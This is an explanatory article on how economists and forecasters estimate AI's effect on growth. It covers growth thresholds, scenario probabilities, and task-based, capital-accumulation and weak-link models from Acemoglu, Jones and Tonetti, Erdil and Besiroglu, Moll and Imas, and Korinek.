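# Economists' probabilities for modest and explosive growth from AI

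## Modest growth, explosive growth and scenario weights

Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect economic growth differ by more than a factor of ten. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year since the late nineteenth century. Many economists expect growth with AI to stay near that pace or rise by a percentage point or two. Some forecasters and AI researchers think AI could push growth past 10 percent a year, and a few talk of 30 percent or more. Many forecasts describe several possible futures, and some assign each one a probability, called a scenario weight.

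These weights matter outside economics too. If growth stays ordinary, the world may stay familiar enough that existing institutions keep working and dangers that do not depend on advanced AI (nuclear war, pandemics, severe climate change) remain among the main ones. The weight on ordinary growth is one imperfect guide to how likely that is.

### Output and how fast it grows

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the goods and services that a country produces in a given period. Gross world product is the same total for the whole world. Economists usually mean real GDP, which is adjusted for inflation, so rising prices alone do not count as growth. GDP per person is GDP divided by population. If real GDP grows by 3 percent and population by 1 percent, real GDP per person grows by about 2 percent.

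Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise quickly while GDP per person hardly moves, for instance if machines make some workers far more productive while many others stop working. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, where capital means machines, buildings, software and the like. Nobody observes TFP directly; economists back it out. In a common textbook form, which Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, also use, output is

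Y = A × L^α × K^(1−α)

where L is labour, K is capital and A is TFP. With α at 0.7, TFP growth is roughly output growth, minus 0.7 times the growth of labour, minus 0.3 times the growth of capital. An economy whose output grows by 2.8 percent while hours worked grow by 1 percent and capital by 3 percent therefore has TFP growth of about 1.2 percent. A point of TFP growth is also worth more than a point of GDP growth. If investment keeps pace with output, an extra point of TFP growth that lasts ends up as about 1.4 extra points of GDP growth in this model.

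US income per person has grown at a steady rate of roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, according to the economist Charles Jones in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. His chart, reproduced by the blog Conversable Economist (2026), compares average income per person since 1870 with a straight 2 percent line. Income fell well below the line in the Great Depression and recovered during and after the Second World War, but the line fits the whole period well. Total GDP grows somewhat faster because the population grows. Its recent five-year average growth rate is 2.4 percent, according to Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey of economists, AI experts, the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments).

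Modest growth is annual growth in a rich economy that stays near its long-run rate or exceeds it by at most about two percentage points. For US income per person, that is growth of up to roughly 4 percent a year.

Because growth compounds, small differences in the growth rate become large differences in output over time. At an annual growth rate g, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years and after 15 years is (1 + g)^15 times its starting level.

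| Growth per year | Years to double | Level after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.35 |
| 2.5% | 28 | 1.45 |
| 3.5% | 20 | 1.68 |
| 5% | 14 | 2.08 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| 15% | 5.0 | 8.1 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 51 |

People tend to misjudge annual growth rates, so Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend first asking how much richer the country will be in 15 years and then working out the rate. Becoming twice as rich takes only 4.7 percent growth a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make the country a hundred times as rich. They add that growth will not jump overnight, so a slow start has to be made up later. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling by year 15 requires about 6.1 percent a year for the other ten.

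People also confuse levels with rates when they compare forecasts. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast growth of over 30 percent a year with the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2 percent to US GDP over ten years. Acemoglu's figure is a change in the level of GDP. Spread over the decade, it is less than 0.2 percentage points of growth a year, so the gap between the two forecasts is even larger than it first appears.

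### What counts as explosive

Explosive growth means growth many times faster than today's, but writers set different thresholds for it. Tom Davidson set his at 30 percent a year in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. World product grows by about 3 percent a year, a little faster than income per person in the richest countries, because population is growing and poorer countries are catching up. Davidson's threshold is therefore about ten times the current rate. By his figures, growth has risen tenfold before, but slowly. It took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, and a few hundred more to reach 3 percent.

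Other sources set the threshold for explosive growth at 15 percent. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a 2022 tournament on catastrophic risks in which forecasters estimated the probability of world output growing that much in a year. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), a wager between the economist Benjamin Moll, the philosopher William MacAskill and three others, uses the same figure for US output per person. Moll and Imas use a lower threshold of 10 percent. They consider growth above it extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years because too many conditions would have to hold at once, and they call 4 to 5 percent "already massive".

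| Source | Growth | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, for Open Philanthropy | over 30% in a year | world product | 2100 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | over 30% above the previous peak | world product | 2100 |
| 2022 tournament, in Hadshar | over 15% above the previous peak | world product | 2100 |
| *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* | at least 15% above the previous peak | US GDP per person | end of 2033 |
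| Moll and Imas | over 10% a year | GDP in advanced economies | next 10–15 years |

The bet's "previous peak" wording excludes recoveries. If a disaster cuts output from 100 to 80 and output then returns to 100 in a single year, that year shows 25 percent growth even though output is no higher than before the disaster. The bet also counts only human beings in its population figure, even if official statistics some day count AI systems as people.

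For a given region and deadline, the probability of reaching a growth threshold must fall as the threshold rises, so a forecaster can't coherently consider growth of at least 30 percent likelier than growth of at least 15 percent. This order need not hold when the regions or deadlines differ. A forecaster could consistently give a 2 percent chance to the US threshold in the bet and a 20 percent chance to Davidson's much higher threshold, because Davidson's allows nearly seventy more years for AI to arrive and spread.

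Region also matters because some economies can grow quickly by catching up with richer ones. A contributor to Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a published debate about world growth of around 20 percent a year, points out that double-digit growth has happened many times in East Asia, including in China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea. Those economies could adopt methods that richer countries already had, which the richest country cannot do. World growth rises substantially only if a large part of the world grows faster. If an economy with a quarter of world output grew by 30 percent while the rest of the world grew by 3 percent, world growth would be just under 10 percent, below every threshold for world output in the table.

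The forecasts also measure growth over different periods. The tournament and the bet require only one extraordinary year, whereas Karger and colleagues asked for annualised growth between the beginning of 2025 and the beginning of 2030, meaning the constant yearly rate that would produce the same total change. One year at 15 percent and four at 2.5 percent give an annualised rate of 4.9 percent, so a boom that is explosive by the one-year measure could be merely good by the five-year one.

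Even forecasts that use the same term may define it differently. Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra used "transformative AI" for AI that drives world growth to 20–30 percent a year, while the survey that followed the 2022 tournament used it for growth above 15 percent in a single year. Two people who expect the same future could therefore give different probabilities of transformative AI.

### Scenarios and their weights

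Some scenarios describe what AI can do, and others describe what happens to the economy. Karger and colleagues wrote three scenarios of the first kind for the end of 2030: slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counts only if some system has it about as reliably as human professionals and costs no more than their salaries, but nobody has to be using that system. The researchers told respondents that regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep AI out of work it could do. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all or nearly all the work people do, are also capability forecasts, so they don't predict when fast growth will begin.

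A business-as-usual scenario describes economic outcomes: AI raises productivity, displaced workers find new work, and growth follows its historical trend. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) connects such outcomes to assumptions about AI. Each of its scenarios (modest, substantial and extreme) specifies how many tasks AI affects, how widely firms use it and how much they gain per task, and a model turns those assumptions into a path for GDP. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 percent a year. But a probability assigned to "rapid" AI progress should not be read as a probability of explosive growth. When Karger and colleagues asked economists to assume a separate rapid-progress scenario, the median forecast for 2025–2029 was growth of 3.3 percent a year.

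Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, which they built to compare assumptions. Karger and colleagues did collect probabilities, though somewhat indirectly. They asked respondents to imagine a panel of experts at the end of 2030 and give the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice as the best match to the world. Strictly, these are probabilities about the panel's choice, so they mix uncertainty about AI with uncertainty about how experts would judge it.

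A made-up example shows how weights and forecasts fit together. A forecaster sees two futures for the next 15 years. In one, business as usual, growth stays at 2 percent. In the other, AI takes over much of the economy's work and growth averages 10 percent. She gives the first a weight of 80 percent and the second 20 percent. The 2 and the 10 are conditional forecasts: each tells what happens if one named scenario comes true, and neither tells how likely that scenario is. Her unconditional forecast is the all-things-considered one, which already averages over both futures:

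0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

The probability of crossing a growth threshold works the same way. If she sees a 30 percent chance of a year with growth above 15 percent in the fast future, and no chance in the ordinary one, her unconditional probability of such a year is 0.2 × 30 percent, or 6 percent.

The 3.6 percent is a mean, and it matches neither future. Her median, the value with half the probability on either side, is 2 percent, because she assigns four-fifths of her probability to that rate. Surveys often report medians, and a median close to the historical trend is compatible with a one-in-five chance of very different growth. Karger and colleagues compared respondents' unconditional forecasts with the weighted average of their conditional ones, treating mean and median as equal. They call that assumption mild, but it is not mild for someone who puts a small weight on a very fast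 future. The comparison was lenient, since it flagged an answer only when the gap was more than five times the unconditional forecast. A stricter rule required the unconditional forecast to lie between the person's lowest and highest conditional ones.

The gap between the mean and the median is wider for the size of the economy than for its growth rate. After 15 years, the economy is 1.35 times today's size in one of the forecaster's scenarios and 4.2 times in the other. The weighted average is about 1.9, the level that steady growth of 4.4 percent would reach. A small weight on a fast scenario can dominate the expected size of the economy without changing the most likely outcome.

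Some growth forecasts are conditional on human-level AI, and others are not. In the Metaculus question *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020), forecasters put the chance at 58 percent that world output will grow by 30 percent or more in at least one of the 15 years after human-level AI arrives. This forecast assumes that human-level AI arrives and doesn't estimate when. A related Metaculus question covers when world output will first exceed 130 percent of its previous peak, whatever the cause. The central estimate is January 2055, with a range from 2035 to 2123.

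Specialists can also confuse conditional and unconditional probabilities. Erdil and Besiroglu write that the odds of "widespread automation and subsequent explosive growth" by the end of the century are about even, which reads as an unconditional probability because it covers both steps. Karger and colleagues, summarising the same work, give 50 percent as the chance of explosive growth if AI that can broadly replace human labour is developed. If a reader puts the chance of such AI at 60 percent, the unconditional reading implies an 83 percent chance of explosive growth once it exists, while the conditional reading implies a 30 percent chance overall.

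## How economic models produce small or explosive effects from AI

Economists use similar tools to reach small and explosive forecasts. They get small forecasts by adding up how much money AI saves on work that people do today. For explosive forecasts, they assume that machines can take over work in general, including research, so that a larger economy can build more machines and grow faster still. Models with bottlenecks can produce either result, depending mostly on how quickly machines take over the last human tasks.

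### Adding up the savings

An accountant's job consists of many tasks, such as matching invoices, drafting reports and calming worried clients. AI might make some of them cheaper and leave the others alone. If firms can then produce the same output with fewer resources, TFP rises by roughly the amount they save:

TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

Under Hulten's theorem, the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is roughly the share of GDP spent on the tasks AI affects, multiplied by the percentage cut in their cost. If AI affects tasks worth 10 percent of GDP and cuts their cost by 20 percent, TFP rises by about 2 percent. The rule works well for small changes but badly for very large ones.

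Daron Acemoglu used it in 2024 to estimate the effect of AI over ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, lists his inputs. AI can help with tasks worth 20 percent of GDP, and firms will find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those, so AI affects 4.6 percent of the economy. In the affected tasks it saves 27 percent of labour costs. Labour accounts for 53.5 percent of the total cost, which makes the overall saving 14.4 percent. The gain is then

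0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

Total factor productivity ends the decade 0.66 percent higher, or about 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year. If investment keeps pace, GDP ends up about 0.9 percent higher.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with inputs based on their own reading of the evidence and got a result ten times as large. The calculator shows both sets of inputs side by side.

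| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP share of tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Part of that share worth automating | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |
| TFP gain per year (percentage points) | 0.07 | 0.68 | about 10 |

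The share of tasks that AI can affect makes the most difference. Raising only that share from 20 to 60 percent lifts Acemoglu's estimate from 0.07 to 0.2 percentage points a year. Also raising the share of affected tasks that are profitable to automate to 50 percent brings it to 0.43, and adding the larger cost saving brings it to 0.64. With Aghion and Bunel's other inputs, 73 percent of affected tasks would have to be profitable to automate for the estimate to reach one point a year.

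Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use a different method, comparing AI with past technological revolutions. The comparison suggests 0.8 to 1.3 points of extra productivity growth a year over the next decade. It doesn't require a list of tasks, but it assumes that AI will matter about as much as those earlier technologies did, which is close to what they are trying to estimate. Data on AI use also raise the formula's estimate. According to *AI Economics* (2026), a personal blog, Anthropic applied the same framework to records of how people use its Claude models and got 0.7 to 1.8 points a year.

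Estimates from economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, fall in between. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Productivity*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) estimate that AI would add 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the United States over a decade, and up to half less in the other large, rich economies of the G7. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) analyse 65 American industries separately and find gains of up to 0.9 points a year, with the largest in knowledge-intensive services and the smallest where work is mostly manual.

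The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, has an estimate closer to Acemoglu's. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026) lists the group's estimate as 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year at the peak, with productivity 1.5 percent higher by 2035 and 3 percent higher by 2055. The boost therefore averages less than 0.1 points a year after 2035. In the model, AI raises the level of output, but growth gradually returns to its earlier rate once firms have adopted it.

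All of these estimates are compatible with modest growth. Even an extra point of TFP growth would add only about 1.4 points to GDP growth. But most of the estimates hold AI's abilities close to their level when the economists did the work. Acemoglu's 27 percent saving, for example, is an average from experiments with writing and customer-service tools that existed by early 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since. His 0.07 is best read as a forecast for a world in which AI stays about as capable as it was then and firms adopt it slowly.

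Better AI raises several inputs at once, and their effects multiply. Doubling Acemoglu's first three inputs makes his estimate eight times as large, or a little over half a percentage point a year. Using the inputs from the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the MIT Stone Center gets 2.1 percentage points a year.

No choice of inputs can make Acemoglu's version of the formula produce explosive growth. Suppose that AI could do every task, that firms found it profitable to use AI for all of them, and that labour became free. With labour at 57 percent of costs, the gain would be 57 percent, or 4.6 percent a year over ten years. The formula is an approximation, and free labour is far outside the range where it works. The formula counts only the savings on existing work and leaves out what the economy might do with an unlimited supply of workers.

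### When capital can do all the work

In the textbook economy with Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3, each doubling of capital raises output by only 23 percent if the workforce stays the same. An eleventh excavator adds little when there are only ten drivers. Because of these diminishing returns, rich countries can't grow quickly just by saving more.

If machines can do everything that workers do, new capital brings its own labour with it. Doubling the capital then doubles output, and the equation becomes very simple:

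Y = a × K

Here a is the output that each dollar of capital yields in a year. If the economy invests a share s of its output and a share δ of its capital wears out each year, it grows at the rate

g = s × a − δ

In an economy run entirely by machines, growth no longer fades as capital accumulates, but it need not be fast. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that the capital stock is 2.5 times yearly output, that the economy invests 20 percent of output and that 5 percent of capital wears out each year. If the machines are no more productive per dollar than today's capital, each dollar of capital yields 40 cents of output a year, and the economy grows at 0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year.

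Explosive growth needs machines that do a worker's job far more cheaply than that. Erdil and Besiroglu work out how cheap. In their model, investment buys ordinary capital and also digital workers, meaning AI systems that each do the work of an average American worker. With no technological progress at all, growth passes 30 percent a year if

cost of a digital worker < $150,000 × s^(10/7)

For an economy that invests 20 percent of its output, the limit is about $15,000. At that cost, each dollar invested yields about $1.50 of output a year, so annual growth is 0.2 × 1.5, or 30 percent. The estimate of the actual cost is also about $15,000. It comes from dividing a rough figure for the computation a human brain does in a year by the computation a dollar buys.

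The same model gives growth of about 11 percent if a digital worker costs $60,000 and about 6 percent if one costs $150,000. The $15,000 figure covers computing and electricity but not the body needed to replace a plumber or a nurse, and it assumes software as efficient as the brain. The calculation also leaves out wear and ageing, a generous assumption for computer chips. On the other hand, Erdil and Besiroglu hold hardware prices constant, although these prices have fallen for decades. They also find that a delay of a few years before investment becomes productive lowers the growth rate only a little.

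Better technology affects predicted growth more than any of these corrections. If each generation of machines is more productive than the last, a keeps rising, so s × a rises too and growth accelerates without limit. This is why Trammell and Korinek conclude in a review of the theory that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically on its own. They are less sure that automating research alone would cause this transformation, though it would speed it up.

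A well-known weakness of the equation is that output must be exactly proportional to capital. If land, minerals or anything else that people cannot build more of also matters, doubling capital yields a little less than double the output, and growth eventually fades. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a think tank's critique of Erdil and Besiroglu, calls this proportionality requirement a knife-edge condition. Economists usually avoid relying on it by assuming that AI also does research.

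### When AI also does research

Ideas differ from machines in that everyone can use the same one at once. A better battery design helps every factory, however many factories there are. So let output depend on ideas A as well as on capital, with some diminishing returns to capital:

Y = A × K^β

Research spending R produces ideas, but each new idea is harder to find than the last:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ / A^φ

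The exponent λ measures how strongly additional research speeds up progress, and φ measures how quickly the easy ideas run out. In the long run, permanently doubling research multiplies TFP (A) by 2^(λ/φ). Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that λ/φ is about 0.32 for the American economy, so doubling research eventually makes TFP about 25 percent higher than it would otherwise be.

Now suppose that machines do both the production and the research, so that money can buy more of either. Take β = 0.9. Doubling the capital multiplies output by 1.87, and doubling the research eventually multiplies it by 1.25. Together they multiply it by 2.33. Twice the inputs gives more than twice the output, the extra output pays for still more inputs, and each doubling comes sooner than the one before. With β = 0.6 the same doubling gives only 1.89 times the output, and the process runs out of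 steam. The border lies where

β + λ/φ = 1

If the value for ideas is 0.32, growth accelerates as long as β is above 0.68. Growth can therefore be explosive even with quite strong diminishing returns to capital.

The figure of 0.32 already accounts for the most common objection, which is that ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom and colleagues found that American research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort that often to keep growth constant. The Foundation for American Innovation has a better version of the objection. The 0.32 describes what happened when rich countries added human researchers over several decades, and it might fall towards zero if a country added millions of artificial ones, though nobody has data on that.

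The same equations give ordinary growth when people do the research, because the number of researchers then depends on the population, which doesn't double just because output does. Erdil and Besiroglu see support for the theory in history, where growth sped up while more food meant more people and levelled off when birth rates fell. If machines replace people in research, more output again leads to more researchers.

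### Tasks that hold back the rest

In the intermediate case between AI slightly lowering costs and machines running the whole economy, AI does most tasks and people do the rest. The outcome then depends on how easily one task can replace another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, the economy can do without a task by doing more of something else, but when σ is below 1, tasks are complements and every one is essential. For example, a hospital with perfect diagnosis would still cure few people if it had no nurses.

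Jones and Tonetti, both at Stanford, call such tasks weak links. They ask what would happen if AI did some of today's tasks in unlimited amounts, while everything else stayed as it is. If those tasks now account for a share s of GDP, output rises by the factor

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Tasks that AI does without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
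| All cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 95% of everything | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. At that value, unlimited free software would raise GDP by less than 1 percent, and unlimited cognitive work would raise it by less than 20 percent. The gains are limited because people spend a smaller share of their income on things that become abundant and a larger share on things that are still scarce. For example, televisions became cheap while child care became expensive. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol.

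The table also shows that the gain depends heavily on σ. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 increases the gain from less than 20 percent to 50 percent. Nobody can measure σ very well for a whole economy. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour, which is related but not the same.

Output can grow quickly even if there is a ceiling on the level it can reach. If AI took over 95 percent of all tasks within ten years, output at σ = 0.3 would rise 3.6-fold, or almost 14 percent a year. If it took thirty years, output would grow a little over 4 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly argue, separately from their research loop, that rapid automation can produce a burst of growth even if the burst doesn't last. With weak links, growth forecasts therefore depend on how fast automation happens.

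### What separates slow acceleration from an explosion

Jones and Tonetti build a full model in which AI automates both production and research, and machines improve as ideas accumulate. Whether growth explodes depends on a number they call Φ, which measures how strongly extra output feeds back into more output. When the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never quite gets there, Φ is approximately

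Φ ≈ (yearly improvement of workers + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / yearly growth of output

The automation rate is the speed at which the set of tasks left to people shrinks. Below 1, growth settles at some steady rate. Above 1, it explodes. The authors assume that workers get 0.5 percent better a year and that output starts out growing at 3 percent. For American private business as a whole, they put the automation rate at 1.7 percent a year, and for the computer industry at 4 percent:

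private business: (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7) / 3 ≈ 1
computers: (0.5 + 1.43 × 4) / 3 ≈ 2

If AI continues the pattern of private business, growth of income per person rises slowly from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. (People still quote gains of 4 percent by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060 from Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft, but the March version replaced those figures.) If instead AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030, approaches 10 percent by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

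The equations no longer apply once they give infinite income, but how fast income grows before that point is informative. Even with Φ at 2, income takes about 40 years from the model's start in 2020 to become infinite, because the weak links have to be removed one after another. A simpler equation with the same feedback and starting growth, but without that gradual process, would reach infinite income in about 23 years.

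Jones and Tonetti think of the two versions as extremes, with the truth somewhere between them. The fast version already looks too fast, since its growth starts at 4.2 percent in 2020 and rises from there, while actual American growth has averaged well below that. The slow version reaches 2.5 percent growth by 2075, but this result is less secure than it appears. Its Φ is 0.95 before rounding, just under the threshold, and would be 1.3 if σ were 0.5 and the other numbers stayed the same. Even with Φ at 0.95, growth reaches 19 percent a year after a very long time.

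The automation rates are also uncertain. The authors got them by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over, a measurement they call "heroic". They estimate that in private business, machines improve at least 3.6 points a year faster than workers, but that figure would fall to at least 0.1 if the true automation rate were half the rate obtained from ChatGPT.

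Economists who argue for explosive growth and those who disagree with them differ surprisingly little about research. Jones and Tonetti use a value of one third, taken from Bloom and colleagues, for how much extra research raises the stock of ideas, and Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.32. The two pairs differ mainly over whether machines will replace people in everything at once or gradually.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the case in which one part of research is automated before the rest. It divides research into sectors, where progress in one raises the productivity of research in the others. Two feedback loops drive growth. In the technological loop, better technology in one sector speeds up discovery in others, which eventually speeds up discovery in the first. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more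 research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are stronger than diminishing returns to ideas.

Neither loop needs to be strong enough by itself. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and output goes to infinity within six years. Davidson and colleagues add that bottlenecks do not change this result as long as AI takes over tasks quickly enough. This is compatible with Jones and Tonetti, whose slow path follows from past automation rates. But the simulation starts with software research fully automated, so the six years do not include the time needed to automate it.

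Two later papers examine that starting point more closely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes three things that people confuse. The first is a feedback loop in which AI helps build better AI, which has existed for a long time. The second is self-sustaining acceleration, which is rarer. Progress speeds up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. The third is an intelligence explosion, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time, and this requires even stronger conditions. A shortage of people, computing power or data could break the loop, although a growing economy can pay for more computing power and data.

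The other paper, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), criticises the usual way of counting artificial researchers. The standard model implausibly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that AI gets out of a given amount of computing power. Copies that need less computing power raise efficiency, but even a million of them may not help if none can do the hardest task.

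### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept the theory. They write that a slightly extended textbook model produces a growth explosion with innocent-looking numbers, and that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits. They also think that the explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening. Their doubts are about the next 10 to 15 years. Double-digit growth in that time would, they argue, need all of the following:

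1. AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research and development, and technology advances explosively.

The condition on spending, which is the weak-links argument in everyday terms, fails if messy jobs, scarce physical inputs or goods that people want from other people take up a growing share of the budget. For example, machines can already pour coffee, but a barista in Washington, DC, earned $17.47 an hour plus tips in 2023, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. As customers get richer, they can afford to keep paying for human service.

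The condition on buyers is the least settled. If most income goes to the owners of machines, they may reinvest nearly all of it, and consumer spending may shrink as a share of output. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, argues that AI innovation could then earn too little, because there would be too few customers for what it makes possible. But spending on building data centres and robots also counts towards GDP. The Foundation for American Innovation, though sceptical of explosive growth, treats shortfalls in demand as temporary and correctable by central banks and governments. Weak demand seems more likely to delay a boom than to prevent one.

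Moll and Imas suggest growth of 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, though they say that this is not a forecast and that the uncertainty is enormous. Their figure is still high for sceptics. It exceeds what Aghion and Bunel's higher estimates would produce and is roughly twice the rate that the slow version of Jones and Tonetti's model reaches in 2075. Growth of 5 percent would be outside the modest range.

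The best reply is that double-digit growth doesn't need all five conditions. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation with cheap digital workers, growth reaches 30 percent even without technological progress. Trammell and Korinek also find that automating production is enough. If the first three conditions hold strongly enough, explosive progress in research would add to growth but isn't required. The condition on cyber incidents is also a matter of degree, since an economy growing by 15 percent could lose a few percent of its output to attacks in one year and still grow by more than 10 percent.

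The conditions also tend to hold or fail together. If each had a 70 percent chance and they were independent, all five would hold with a probability of only 17 percent. But AI that can do nearly all jobs can probably do research too, and the prospect of such AI is what makes firms invest. The more closely the conditions move together, the nearer the joint probability comes to 70 percent. A list of requirements makes an outcome look unlikely partly because readers multiply in their heads. (The 70 percent is only an example. Moll and Imas attach no probabilities to their conditions.)

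Partial automation may have larger effects than the weak-links table suggests. In GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI does only 30 percent of economically useful tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI to do 50 to 70 percent of them. Potlogea and Ho write that they had expected explosive growth from the model, but not so early. These results differ less than they seem to from Jones and Tonetti's gain of less than 20 percent from automating all cognitive work, because the two models measure different things. Jones and Tonetti stop automation at a third of the economy and calculate how much higher output ends up, while the GATE figure is the annual growth rate while automation is still spreading.

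Some critics think weak-links models measure the wrong thing. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* observes that there is nothing particularly "AI" about Jones and Tonetti's model, since a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. A model fitted to tractors, assembly robots and office software can only treat AI as more of the same, perhaps at the speed of computers. This is a fair complaint about the slow version, but it doesn't supply a better automation rate. The optimists' models take their rates from assumptions or from trends in AI itself.

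Erdil and Besiroglu's broader complaint is that many objections come without numbers. Saying that energy, land or regulation will slow growth doesn't establish whether they would hold it to 3 percent or to 25. Of these objections, Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation most seriously, but to prevent explosive growth, rules would usually need lasting coordination between countries that each stand to gain from abandoning it. This argument is strong over a whole century but weaker against Moll and Imas, because a decade of slow approvals and national rules could be enough to delay a boom beyond the period they consider.

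Part of the dispute comes from different time horizons. Moll and Imas explicitly leave 2080 and 2100 aside, while Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth is about as likely as not by the end of the century. These views are compatible. Moll and Imas's view is harder to reconcile with the six-year simulation, unless full automation of software research is many years away.

History doesn't settle the question either. In Asterisk's 2023 debate, Tamay Besiroglu argued that acceleration on this scale is something of a historical norm, because farming societies probably grew much faster than hunter-gatherers and industrial ones much faster than farmers. His opponent had already warned that a model's simplifications become less reliable the further it is applied from what it was built to explain. That warning applies to both sides. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?*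 (2026) uses Jones and Tonetti's paper as the example, since its growth rates exceed 20 percent under some assumptions and stay ordinary under others. To get a probability from such a model, a forecaster must first decide how likely each set of assumptions is.

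## Business-as-usual, baseline and aggressive scenarios, and the odds researchers give

In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (2023), Anton Korinek gave each of three scenarios for AI and the economy a probability of more than 10 percent. In 2026 he and four co-authors published three new scenarios without probabilities. Other researchers have directly estimated the probability of explosive growth.

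### Korinek's three scenarios

Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, was writing for policymakers in a magazine of the International Monetary Fund. His scenarios differ in what AI can eventually do and how soon:

- Business as usual: AI raises productivity and automates some cognitive tasks, and the workers it displaces move into new jobs that are, on average, more productive than their old ones.
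- Baseline: AI advances gradually to AGI over 20 years, so by about 2043 it can do all the work that people do.
- Aggressive: the same thing happens in five years, by the end of 2028.

The two deadlines match the ends of a range that Korinek quotes from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. The word "baseline" is a little misleading because forecasters often use it for the outcome they think most likely, and Korinek did not say that AGI in 20 years was more likely than the other two scenarios.

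### Whether human work has a most complex task

The economics comes from a model in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), which breaks work into very small tasks and ranks them by complexity. As technology improves, machines take over increasingly complex tasks, and people do the rest. The long-run outcome depends on whether there is a limit to how complex tasks can be.

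Suppose that each time AI becomes able to handle tasks ten times as complex, it takes over a tenth of the work that people still do. After ten such steps, people still do 35 percent of the original tasks, and they never run out. But if the most complex task a human brain can do is six steps away, people have nothing left to do after the sixth. The business-as-usual scenario assumes that task complexity has no limit, while the AGI scenarios assume a limit that AI reaches in 20 years (baseline) or five (aggressive).

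Unlimited task complexity isn't enough to protect wages. If each step of automation took over nine-tenths of the remaining work, people would do only a thousandth of the original tasks after three steps, even though some work would always remain. Korinek and Suh therefore also require the distribution of tasks to have a thick enough tail, meaning that a lot of human work is very complex.

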